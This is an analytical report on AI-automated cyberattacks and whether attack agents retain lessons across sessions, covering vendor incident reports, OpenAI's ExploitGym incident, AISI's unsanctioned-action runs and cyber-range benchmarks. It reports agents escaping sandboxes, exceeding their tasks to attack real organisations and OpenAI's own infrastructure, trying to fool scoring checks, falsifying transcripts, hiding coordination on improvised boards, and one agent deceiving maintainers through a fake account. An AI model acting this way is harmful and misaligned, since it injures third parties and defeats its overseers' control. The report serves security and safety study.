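The n8n scan is too small to rule this out. If the agent had checked 50 randomly chosen servers and found no open form, up to about 6% of all servers could still have one, at 95% confidence. That would be roughly 1,500 of the 25,209 installations, although some of those would run versions without the flaw. If many of the 50 never responded, the upper limit would be higher. The true number could also be close to zero.

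The logs don't support Paganini's suggestion that the settings happened to be "tighter than average". Every form the agent found required a login, so judging from this sample, the settings could have been normal. The attack failed against every target it reached, so it came close to succeeding only in the sense that a different setting would have changed the result.

The agent also never overcame an obstacle. IANS writes that the targets' defences made the AI "give up at first resistance", while Paganini writes that DeepSeek moved on "rather than giving up". Both are describing its decision to leave Langflow for n8n. That was a sensible choice for an attacker with no particular victim in mind, and it depended on the previous result, but it is a limited form of adaptation because the agent avoided the problem instead of solving it. JADEPUFFER's agent, by contrast, repaired its failed login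 and got in. An agent that can only change targets is a threat to whoever has the weakest settings, but much less of a threat to an organisation that has closed the obvious gaps.

That limit may not apply to other agents, even ones that run on DeepSeek's models. In November 2026, Unit 42 reported that attackers had used the Cairn framework to breach targets autonomously. The same month, the security company Malbear Labs described another agent whose files had been left open to the internet. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that this agent ran on DeepSeek Flash and spent more than two weeks attacking a telecommunications provider and 13 organisations that used its infrastructure. When security software blocked one of its methods, the agent changed its approach without being told to, and it wrote a replacement for a tool that the software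 had blocked.

Malbear found more than 70 session transcripts and the operator's mostly brief messages, so it is easier to tell what the agent did by itself than in knaithe's case. The results of the attack are less certain. The agent reported reaching millions of patient records, but Mascellino notes that Malbear doesn't say whether it checked such claims with any victim. With so many sessions, researchers could look for lessons that the agent saved early and used later. Showing that the agent improved would be harder, because an agent that spends two weeks in connected networks collects passwords and maps of the systems. These should make it faster there even if it would do no better against a company it had never attacked.

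## Campaigns reported by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Outsiders saw knaithe's files only because his agent made a mistake. AI companies routinely see some attackers' work because they keep records of requests to their models, and large security companies collect traces from the victims of many attackers. Between November 2025 and December 2026, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft used such data to describe attacks in which AI did much of the work. The attacks were fast and often adjusted to failures, but the clearest changes each took place within a single attack. Readers can't check much of these accounts, because each company holds most of the evidence for its own.

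| Case | What the company saw directly | What it inferred | Missing from public accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, November 2025: GTG-1002 | Use of its model, Claude | Claude's share of the work | Victims' names, requests to Claude, technical traces |
| Google, September 2026: credential theft | Traces of a break-in at a client | The attacker's motive | The victim's name, results over time |
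| Google, November 2026: exploit_agent | Attack software and stolen data on a server | Who was behind it | Success rate, number of attempts |
| Microsoft, December 2026: internet provider | Commands from the victim's servers, an AI attack console | That AI sped up the attack | The victim's name, who or what chose each step |

### Claude's work for GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins.

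GTG-1002 ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, inside a framework it had built. The framework divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source programs, and the group mainly wrote code to connect them to Claude.

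Claude adapted within the session, using the results of its actions to decide what to try next. For example, when it found passwords, it tried them on other systems and worked out which services each one gave access to.

People made the main decisions. An operator entered each target, approved the move from scouting to attacking, authorised the use of stolen passwords to move through a network and decided which data to take. Anthropic nevertheless believes this was the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", a claim that is defensible only if "largely" allows for these decisions.

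### What the 80 to 90% measures

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, meaning the individual steps of the attacks rather than the choice of targets and aims. It based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity, but doesn't say whether the percentage is a share of requests, finished tasks or hours, which could each give a very different figure.

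Anthropic gives times for two of its examples. In one, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw and breaking in through it, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes on review and approval. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours on a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. If the operator's shortest time goes with Claude's shortest, and the longest with the longest, the operator's share of the total time was about 3 to 5%. Anthropic puts human effort overall at 10 to 20%, so either it counted something other than time or people did substantial work that the examples leave out.

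Counting actions would overstate how much of an attack's decision-making was automated. A simple password-guessing script makes almost every login attempt in an attack, but people make most of the decisions.

Humans had to build the framework, invent the cover story that got Claude to cooperate and check what Claude reported. The first two jobs may have taken weeks, and Anthropic doesn't say whether its estimate includes them. Building a framework adds little work per target for a group that attacks 30 organisations, but much more for a group that attacks only one.

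Anthropic also argues that the pace "proves" Claude was working autonomously. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second. No person could type that fast, but a program could send prewritten requests at that speed. The contents of the requests would be better evidence. Anthropic could read them, so its conclusion may well be right, but it did not publish any of them.

Security researchers criticised the report for such gaps soon after it came out. Some doubted that Claude had needed so little human help. Others objected that Anthropic had left out indicators of compromise, technical traces such as internet addresses and file hashes that let other organisations search their own records for the same attacker. Anthropic also doesn't explain why it believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Companies usually keep victims' names private, and Anthropic says it shared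 information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, but nobody else could confirm any of the break-ins.

### Notes that outlasted the session

GTG-1002's framework had a memory outside the model. It tracked how far each attack had progressed and combined the results of many sessions. Claude also kept text files listing the services it had found, the passwords and data it had collected, and the methods it had used. These files let an attack resume after an interruption and let a new operator take over without reconstructing what had happened. Anthropic thinks the group later passed its access to other teams.

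The notes went beyond in-session adaptation because they outlasted the session. But Anthropic mainly describes them as a way to continue or hand over the same attack, not to help with later ones. It also says that Claude kept a separate context for each target. That would keep the attacks from getting mixed up, but it would also mean that an agent working on a bank didn't see what another had found at a chemical company.

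Anthropic's account doesn't rule out that an operator copied a useful method from one set of notes to another. It doesn't give the order of the attacks or the result of each, so readers can't compare early targets with later ones.

Claude's notes were not always true. Anthropic found that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, so they lost some of the time they had saved. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Newer models may make such mistakes less often, but the agent that attacked a European telecommunications provider in 2026 also reported successes, and nobody is known to have checked these with the victims.

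False results are a particular problem for an attack tool with a memory, because a mistake in its notes can mislead every later session. A tool that saved every conclusion it reached could therefore get worse with experience. If a saved password doesn't work, the next login fails and the agent can delete the password. But if the agent wrongly records that a stolen document is secret, no error message will reveal the mistake.

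### A credential theft in under six hours

In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described an attacker, probably a criminal after money, who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems earlier that year. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker then built a framework from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for agents. The agents stole thousands of login credentials belonging to other organisations in less than six hours. They handled errors and switched internet addresses without an operator. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's systems.

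SecurityBrief Asia reports that the attackers planned, built and carried out the campaign in six hours. That is fast, since a person starting from nothing would usually need longer to build such a system. But the six hours probably include some human work, so the figure doesn't show how long the agents worked alone.

Solving an error without help is in-session adaptation. The agents also followed "playbooks", text files with instructions for scanning for targets and collecting credentials. Playbooks can contain lessons from earlier attacks, but SiliconANGLE describes these as "preconfigured", so any lessons in them had probably come from a person. According to CyberInsider, Google stressed the operation's speed and independence and said the techniques were not new.

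A theft of thousands of credentials could help show whether agents improve as they go, as could the Italian campaign, with its many break-ins in a few hours. But accounts of the theft give only the total.

Google also found an exposed server with an AI platform called Recon, which had a file named KNOWLEDGE.md and a folder named "memory". CyberInsider reports that Recon was later found as a working dashboard that could organise and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets. Recon was clearly designed to store information, but CyberInsider doesn't say what the file or folder contained, or whether an agent had written any of it. Recon could use the stolen secrets in later attacks, but each secret would give access only to what it belonged to, as with the PINs that PROMPTSPY records.

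By October, attackers could use ready-made frameworks instead of assembling their own. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes recent break-ins in which attackers used ARTEX and similar frameworks. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups, including Salt Typhoon, that had used ARTEX to "accelerate their existing workflows", such as scouting networks and attacking passwords. If ARTEX's developers release a better version, all six groups may become more successful in the same week, even though no copy of the tool has learned from an attack.

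### exploit_agent and the missing human

In November, Google made its boldest claim, about a framework called exploit_agent that its researchers had found on a server an attacker had left exposed. Comparing a program's code before and after a security fix can reveal the original flaw. According to Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, exploit_agent continuously compared versions of popular web applications, inferred the flaw behind each fix, wrote an attack and launched it automatically. Anyone who had not yet installed the fix could be attacked. The framework could use several commercial models as well as models that ran locally.

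Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop". The news article *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) goes slightly further, describing an operation that AI ran with no human at any stage.

A framework found on a server shows what its owner had prepared to do, which may differ from what the framework did. This server also held victims' data, so somebody had almost certainly used the server in real attacks. But they could have stolen some or all of that data with other tools on the server, such as scripts for guessing passwords and for installing web shells (small programs that let an attacker control a web server). To connect exploit_agent to a particular break-in, investigators would need its logs, or a victim's records that match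 an attack it had written.

Google may have such evidence. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst there, says in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that this was the first example her team had identified of an attacker automating every step from finding a flaw to using it to enter organisations. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, was more careful, saying only that the attacker had a system "set up to go" from a newly released fix to an attempted break-in. A recovered framework can prove that claim by itself.

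The evidence about the owner is also weak. Google's attribution to Russian speakers is based on comments in the code, including an instruction to enter access keys "right here, not in the chat". That instruction would make sense if a chatbot had helped write the file, and the comment might then mainly show which language somebody used with the chatbot.

Otto, Riley and Information Age don't report a success rate, the number of attempts or the typical time from a fix to an attack. They also don't mention whether exploit_agent learned from its failures. It launched its own attacks, so it could in principle have detected which ones failed, rewritten them or saved the reasons they failed for use on later fixes.

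Even a framework that ignored its failures could look as if it were learning. Each fix that a software company releases provides material for a new attack, so exploit_agent's owner might be able to break into more kinds of software every month without the framework getting any better at devising attacks.

### Hundreds of attacks that did not work

On October 21, 2026, developers released fixes for two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Hundreds of purported attack programs for these flaws appeared within days, according to Otto, but most did not work, and AI had probably written them.

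We can't infer much about exploit_agent from the failure rate, because Otto doesn't link it to these programs. People may have published many of them without testing, whereas exploit_agent at least ran what it wrote. The episode is still a reason not to measure attackers' abilities by the number of attacks they produce. Other agents may also use the broken programs. Knaithe's agent, for instance, chose published attack code partly because it was popular.

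Language models can produce working attacks quickly when people use them with more care. Riley reports that researchers used them to build working attacks within a day of the disclosure of two flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. Four days after the disclosure, a campaign hit hundreds of organisations. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, believes the attackers built their tools with language models. In one case, the attackers gained the highest level of access to a network within minutes.

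Google also counted 22 zero-days (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about) in use by attackers in August, up from about 11 per month earlier in the year. AI may have contributed to the increase, but a single month's count isn't enough to identify the cause.

Google's reports may show less steady progress in a single technology than they seem to. Riley notes that Google had not seen any fully autonomous attack pipelines in use in September but had by November. According to CyberInsider, however, the September statement meant only that Google had not seen systems find and exploit zero-days by themselves. exploit_agent worked from published fixes, so it would not contradict that narrower statement.

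On either reading, the two reports concern different attackers with different tools, and Google may have found in November what already existed in September. Vanderlee told Information Age that agents now "troubleshoot errors" and reach their goals in seconds or minutes. She also said the underlying models are continually improving. That improvement doesn't require the tools to learn.

### Failures and corrections at an internet provider

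Microsoft's report contains the most detailed record of adaptation in this group. *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) describes what Microsoft called a "rapid, adaptive intrusion" at an unnamed internet provider. *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attacker was searching customer records about seven minutes after the first command Microsoft recovered, and placed web shells on three more servers within 13 minutes. *Attackers use AI to target Linux systems at key firms* (Geller, 2026) adds that the whole attack took a few hours and that many of its steps overlapped.

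Microsoft counted the seven minutes from the first recovered command, so the attacker could have spent much longer finding a way in.

The attacker changed course repeatedly. After failed logins, the attacker tried other accounts and settings. When a program for reading scan results could not handle some of the formatting, the attacker fixed the program. When some servers could not connect directly to the outside, the attacker found one that could and sent the others' traffic through it. As with JADEPUFFER's failed login, each correction fitted a particular problem, which is good evidence that the attacker was reading and responding to the results.

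The evidence that AI made those corrections is weaker. Microsoft traced the hacked servers' connections to an internet address where it found a console for CyberStrikeAI, an AI platform for authorised security tests. The console links the attacker to the tool, but Microsoft said that it doesn't show "how work was divided between the operator and AI capabilities". A skilled person with ordinary scripts could have made some of the same corrections, although probably not so many in parallel. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP's Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) reports that Microsoft thought AI had sped up the cycle of failure and correction, but did not consider it established that the AI was fully autonomous.

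The attacker came close to learning by discovering a way to upload files through one application and then reusing it on several servers, which made the later break-ins easier. But this happened within one attack, on servers that belonged to the same company and probably had similar software, so the method would probably be little help against other companies. Separate times for the three servers would show how much the discovery helped, but the published accounts give only the total of 13 minutes.

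The attacker later replaced the CyberStrikeAI console with a modified version of ARTEX, renamed Hounded, so a faster attack on the next victim might be due only to the new tool.

Microsoft also found seven other break-ins with similar task naming, command style and cycles of trying, failing and correcting. The targets included a government body, a retailer and a national rail operator. But ThreatRoundup notes that Microsoft could not tie the break-ins to a single console, operator or campaign, so we can't tell from them whether a tool improved from one attack to the next. The similarities might only mean that several attackers used the same model or framework.

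### Evidence that only one company holds

All three companies profit from interest in AI attacks. Anthropic ended its account of GTG-1002 by urging security teams to try AI for defence, and said its investigators had used Claude extensively. Google published its advice on ARTEX with an invitation to hire Mandiant, its incident response business. Microsoft supplied search queries for Defender, its security product. An attack described as a "first" also gets more attention than another fast break-in that uses familiar methods.

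The companies' interests don't all favour exaggeration. Anthropic had to admit that spies had used its product to attack governments and companies, and that the product had invented results. Microsoft stated the limits of its evidence when it could have implied that CyberStrikeAI had run the attack on the internet provider. Details like these deserve more trust than the superlatives around them. But an admission can also help the company that makes it. For example, Anthropic's product may seem less dangerous if Claude makes too many mistakes to run an attack alone.

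Microsoft published an internet address, a domain name and a file hash from the attack on the internet provider, so other companies can search for them in their own records. Anthropic released nothing comparable about GTG-1002. Such data would not let outsiders verify the 80 to 90% figure anyway, because that depends on the conversations with Claude. An independent auditor with access to those conversations could check the figure without publishing them.

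Each company also sees only part of what attackers do. Anthropic said it could observe only the use of Claude. Google Threat Intelligence Group has a wider view because it draws on Mandiant's investigations, activity on Gemini and its own research. But exploit_agent could use models from several sources, so any single provider might have seen only part of its work.

Some attackers avoid AI providers' services. According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), Google suspects that a China-linked group, UNC6508, ran freely available models inside hacked cloud systems, where AI companies could not monitor their use. Another China-linked group asked Gemini for help building an automated attack framework but never got past the attempt, and Google disabled the assets involved. Provider reports may therefore reveal more about attackers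 who use monitored services than about more cautious ones.

These blind spots limit evidence of learning more than evidence of speed or autonomy, because a tool's saved lessons normally stay on the attacker's computers. A company could record every attack perfectly and still miss that the tool learned between them. But a company with records of several attacks by the same tool could publish their order, the number of attempts, the outcomes and how often a person intervened, without naming a victim or describing a technique.

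## Test agents that attacked real systems in July 2026

In July 2026, agents in two security tests attacked real organisations. Unlike the companies that report on criminals' attacks, the people running the tests could read nearly everything the agents had done and shared. In both cases, agents used information that other agents had left earlier, but neither case shows that this made them better at breaking into new targets.

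### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 7, OpenAI began running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether an agent can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. The agents escaped their closed test environment by exploiting flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

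OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour: two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and that about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

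Many of the agents had tasks that may be impossible. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among these 198. Within hours, agents had worked out how to get the flag, the hidden string that proves success, without breaking into their target. But they assumed that the scoring system would read their logs and reject a flag obtained this way, so they began looking for ways to fool the scoring system.

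Hugging Face seemed a promising place to find out how the scoring worked. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scoring system and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It labeled the scoring system as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check these labels closely, and OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions.

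### Notes for the next agent

About ten hours after one agent started the main message board, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger token budget. The first agent sent it a file of notes. The second agent skipped an inspection that the notes described as done, then gave other agents hundreds of assignments.

Agents also used one another's failures to decide what to avoid. One agent volunteered for an experiment that could end its own run, then stopped posting. Within about ten minutes, others had concluded that it would not return and warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

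The agents' computers sometimes reset, which returned an agent's memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board. One agent found messages there that it had written but that were no longer in its memory.

The attack on Hugging Face spread through the board too. One agent found a weakness, another reproduced the result and posted it, and hundreds more switched from other projects. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in.

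An agent that changes its next step after reading a message is adapting within a session. When the message outlasts the agent that wrote it and helps a later one, the group has retained information across sessions, even though no single agent has. These messages are stronger evidence of retention than knaithe's stored skills, because the investigators could trace messages from the agents that wrote them to the agents that used them.

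### A wrong lesson, widely shared

The agents were trying to fool a check that did not exist. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym looked only at the flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting the one it had worked out. Agents spread the mistake through the board as efficiently as they spread discoveries, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task in case the imaginary check disqualified them.

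The agents also tried to predict the computer resets. They saw patterns in a few events, told others to prepare and were wrong. With more data, some of them eventually built an automatic log of resets. This was a better method, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents learned only a minor detail from it.

The agents put most of their shared effort into one benchmark and one company. Some of their attack techniques might also have helped against new targets, but the investigation did not test this, so it doesn't show a lasting gain in skill.

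Comparing agents that used the board with agents that didn't would not settle the question either. Agents with impossible tasks were much more likely to look for help, so the board's users might have scored worse even if it had taught them a lot. Some of the group's successes could also be due to the number of agents trying, just as a single tool can succeed more often with more attempts.

Some results did depend on cooperation. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it couldn't watch the scoring that followed. Several agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after they had finished, and later agents used it to plan more precise experiments. Wijk and colleagues believe that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability could not have achieved some of the group's milestones alone, but they say the difficulty of these milestones is hard to judge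 without further experiments. The agents never found the general way to fool the scoring system that they were looking for.

A cleaner test would give half of a group of fresh agents an archive of the board, then compare the two halves on systems the archive doesn't mention.

### What training left behind

OpenAI had accidentally run part of such an experiment. Agents had used an earlier message board in May and June, and their activity overloaded the service behind it. On July 6, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the service with no messages. By July 8, agents had built a new board.

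Their training may have led them to do this. OpenAI found that agents had occasionally used improvised channels during training and that the training process had then rewarded this. In one training run for the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The model also probed systems outside its task more often. Training changes a model's weights, so these habits could persist even if all the agents' messages were lost.

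The new board could also have been a fresh invention. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file had already thought of leaving a note for others. In July, the agent that founded the main board noticed that it could create folders there, and seven hours later it began using their names as messages. That delay looks more like working something out than following a learned procedure. OpenAI says only that training "likely" made the idea more evident.

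Either way, OpenAI's training process, not the agents, changed the weights. The company measured how often the model misbehaved, not how often it succeeded against new targets. The change in behaviour is lasting, but it is not self-improvement as defined here.

On July 19, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the same internal service. They used these to regain administrator access, then took control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The later agents started from work the earlier ones had finished, so gains were clearly retained across sessions and even across models. But the keys were specific to the system under attack.

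### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered its own incident on July 28. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models attempted two cyber ranges. These agents did not have to escape, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access. In 10 runs, they took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations that went beyond the test:

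| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

That is about 21% of the runs with Mythos 5 and 3% of those with GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere. One Mythos 5 agent carried out most of the actions in a single line of activity. It left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. The runs therefore influenced one another, and one agent's behaviour may have added several runs to the count.

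The same agent was very persistent. The technical report quoted by Willison (2026) covers 34.5 hours of its main attack, an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent opened a second account to pose as an independent supporter and emailed the project's maintainers under invented names. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas then warned the maintainer about the code. The agent denied the accusation and used the second account to back up its denial. It also edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

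The agent repeatedly adjusted to opposition, which is good evidence that it adapted within the session. The incident is weaker evidence of skill, because the maintainer still refused the code and the agent had apparently picked a project unrelated to its task. The closest it came to success was brief access to an isolated environment where a suspicious outsider was testing the code.

AISI reports that later agents reused earlier material, but it does not report that they did better with it. It says that the most serious attempts failed and that the others had at most a limited effect. SecurityBrief UK goes further, describing the 19 actions as connected behaviours in which agents "refined tactics that had worked", which would suggest that the agents improved.

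Setbacks don't fully explain why the agents went so far. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. But in others, the agent went that far even though it had what it needed. OpenAI saw a similar pattern on ExploitGym, where agents rarely gave up. An agent's chance of using the message board or joining the attack could rise with the difficulty of its task and the amount of reasoning it was allowed.

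### What full transcripts can settle

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, five days before OpenAI publicly took responsibility. The company could tell from its own records that an agent system had attacked it, but not which model was involved, as Willison (2026) notes in another post. OpenAI's transcripts showed which models were involved and that the agents had chosen the target themselves.

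Like knaithe's logs, the transcripts also contain the agents' stated reasons for changing course, which Clark did not have for JADEPUFFER's failed login.

Test records also include failures and uneventful runs. AISI found no unsanctioned action in 112 of its 122 runs, whereas a list of reported attacks doesn't include the total number of runs needed to calculate such a rate. Outsiders can sometimes recover much of what agents wrote to each other without their transcripts. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's agents apparently spent about six weeks exchanging answers and evasion tactics on a small German programming wiki, and researchers later reconstructed around 18,000 posts. The posts show what the agents shared, but to find out whether it helped, the researchers would also need to know how the agents that read them performed afterwards.

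Even the transcripts from OpenAI have gaps. Wijk and colleagues believe they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity, and nearly all of their data came from July 7 to 13. The transcripts lacked exact times for individual actions, whereas Sysdig's records of JADEPUFFER had times to the second. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts while testing ways to mislead the scoring system. The researchers found only small, obvious falsifications but could not rule out subtler ones.

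The three researchers also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report before publication. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised these "extremely restrictive terms", but the researchers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it in the report.

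Some questions may have no clear answer even with every transcript. AISI could not establish when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it believed the situation was a fictional exercise.

### Agents under test and criminals' tools

Criminals don't normally have access to the agents in these tests. OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it. It also let some agents do far more reasoning than its products allow. Both organisations had switched off filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do. Out-Law notes that AISI had not told its agents what they must not do on the internet.

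These choices greatly affected the agents' behaviour. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its ordinary product software and instructions could cut the rate at which agents compromised systems outside their task by a factor of more than 100. But the experiments measured how often agents attack without being asked, not how often they would attack for a criminal, who may have bypassed the safeguards or chosen an open model with few of them.

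The agents also had unusual goals. Hundreds of them spent days investigating a scoring system that no criminal's agent would care about, so their choice of targets is a poor guide to what criminals will attack. The way they shared information may be more relevant. An attacker could give agents a shared store of notes instead of waiting for them to improvise one, and the suspected China-linked attacker had already given an agent lasting memory by combining Hexstrike with Graphiti. OpenAI expects attackers to adopt large groups of cooperating agents, but its own incident can't show how well such groups would work with the models, budgets and targets that criminals have.

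## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges

The July runs in which agents attacked real people were part of a larger testing programme that normally keeps agents inside simulated networks. AISI uses these networks, along with shorter hacking puzzles, to compare successive AI models. Between 2024 and late 2026, agents went from barely starting an attack to completing one every time on AISI's hardest range. This improvement reflects better models and larger token budgets. Because the tests measure how well each model attacks, it doesn't show that any agent got better with experience.

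### Thirty-two steps through a network

AISI's corporate range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the attack as a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network but no passwords. It has to find weaknesses, steal credentials and move from one computer to another until it reaches a protected database, according to the news site The Decoder.

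An attempt's score is the number of steps the agent completes before it finishes, gets stuck or runs out of tokens. AISI averages the scores, usually over ten attempts. Counting steps gives partial credit, so the score can show progress among models that never finish. But the steps may not be equally hard, so an agent that completes half of them may have done much more or less than half the work. AISI also cautions that the score doesn't show why an agent stalled. GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then fell behind. It may have lacked a hacking skill that the next step required or been unable to keep a long plan going.

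An agent has to adapt within the session during a long attack because the later steps depend on what the earlier ones find. It can't know in advance which password it will find or which computer that password will open. Somebody who had the solution could write a script for all 32 steps, but the agent has to work out the steps from the results of its own commands.

Many older models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned poorly over long tasks, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. A long attempt also produces more text than a model can read at once. For that study, AISI gave its agents a compaction tool to fit more of their history in the same space. Such a tool can help an agent on step 20 recall what it found on step 3 of the same attempt, but it doesn't carry memory over to later sessions.

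If all 32 steps were equally hard, an agent with a 96.3% chance of eventually getting past each one would complete the attack in 30% of its attempts (0.963³² ≈ 0.30). With a 98.4% chance at each step, it would complete 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty, but a slightly better ability to recover from errors could still double the number of complete attacks.

### From two steps to a complete attack

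AISI compared seven models in *How do frontier AI agents perform in multi-step cyber-attack scenarios?* With a budget of 10 million tokens, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps on The Last Ones, while Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 9.8. Neither model completed the attack.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it finished in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all 10, so the seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18.

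| Model | Token budget | Result on The Last Ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 100 million | 22 steps on average; 3 of 10 attempts complete |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 2 of 10 attempts complete, later given as 3 of 10 |
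| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 100 million | 6 of 10 attempts complete |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the range. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's original figure of 2 complete attacks in 10 attempts. AISI's later post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gives 3 in 10 and doesn't explain the difference.

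The two versions of Mythos Preview show how a tool can seem to learn when its developer has updated the model. Anthropic gave AISI a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in the model's development) under the same name, and the number of complete attacks rose from 3 in 10 attempts to 6 in 10. With so few attempts, chance alone could easily produce that difference. But the newer version also completed 3 of 10 attempts on a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before.

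Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step simulated attack on an industrial control system. The earlier version of Mythos Preview had failed on this range, but AISI noted that it got stuck in the section with ordinary office technology. The failure therefore provides little evidence about whether the model could attack industrial equipment.

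By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete The Last Ones, The Decoder reports. Models that anyone can download were some months behind. AISI found that GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months earlier, and that DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. But an attempt with 100 million tokens cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so an attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek attempts for the price of one Opus attempt. The extra attempts would help if they failed for different reasons, but not if they all got stuck at the same step.

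### Zero Energy

AISI needed a harder test, so it spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no route planted for agents to find, and its security is much stronger. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

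AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beat the range in all 12 of its runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat it in 11, and an infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

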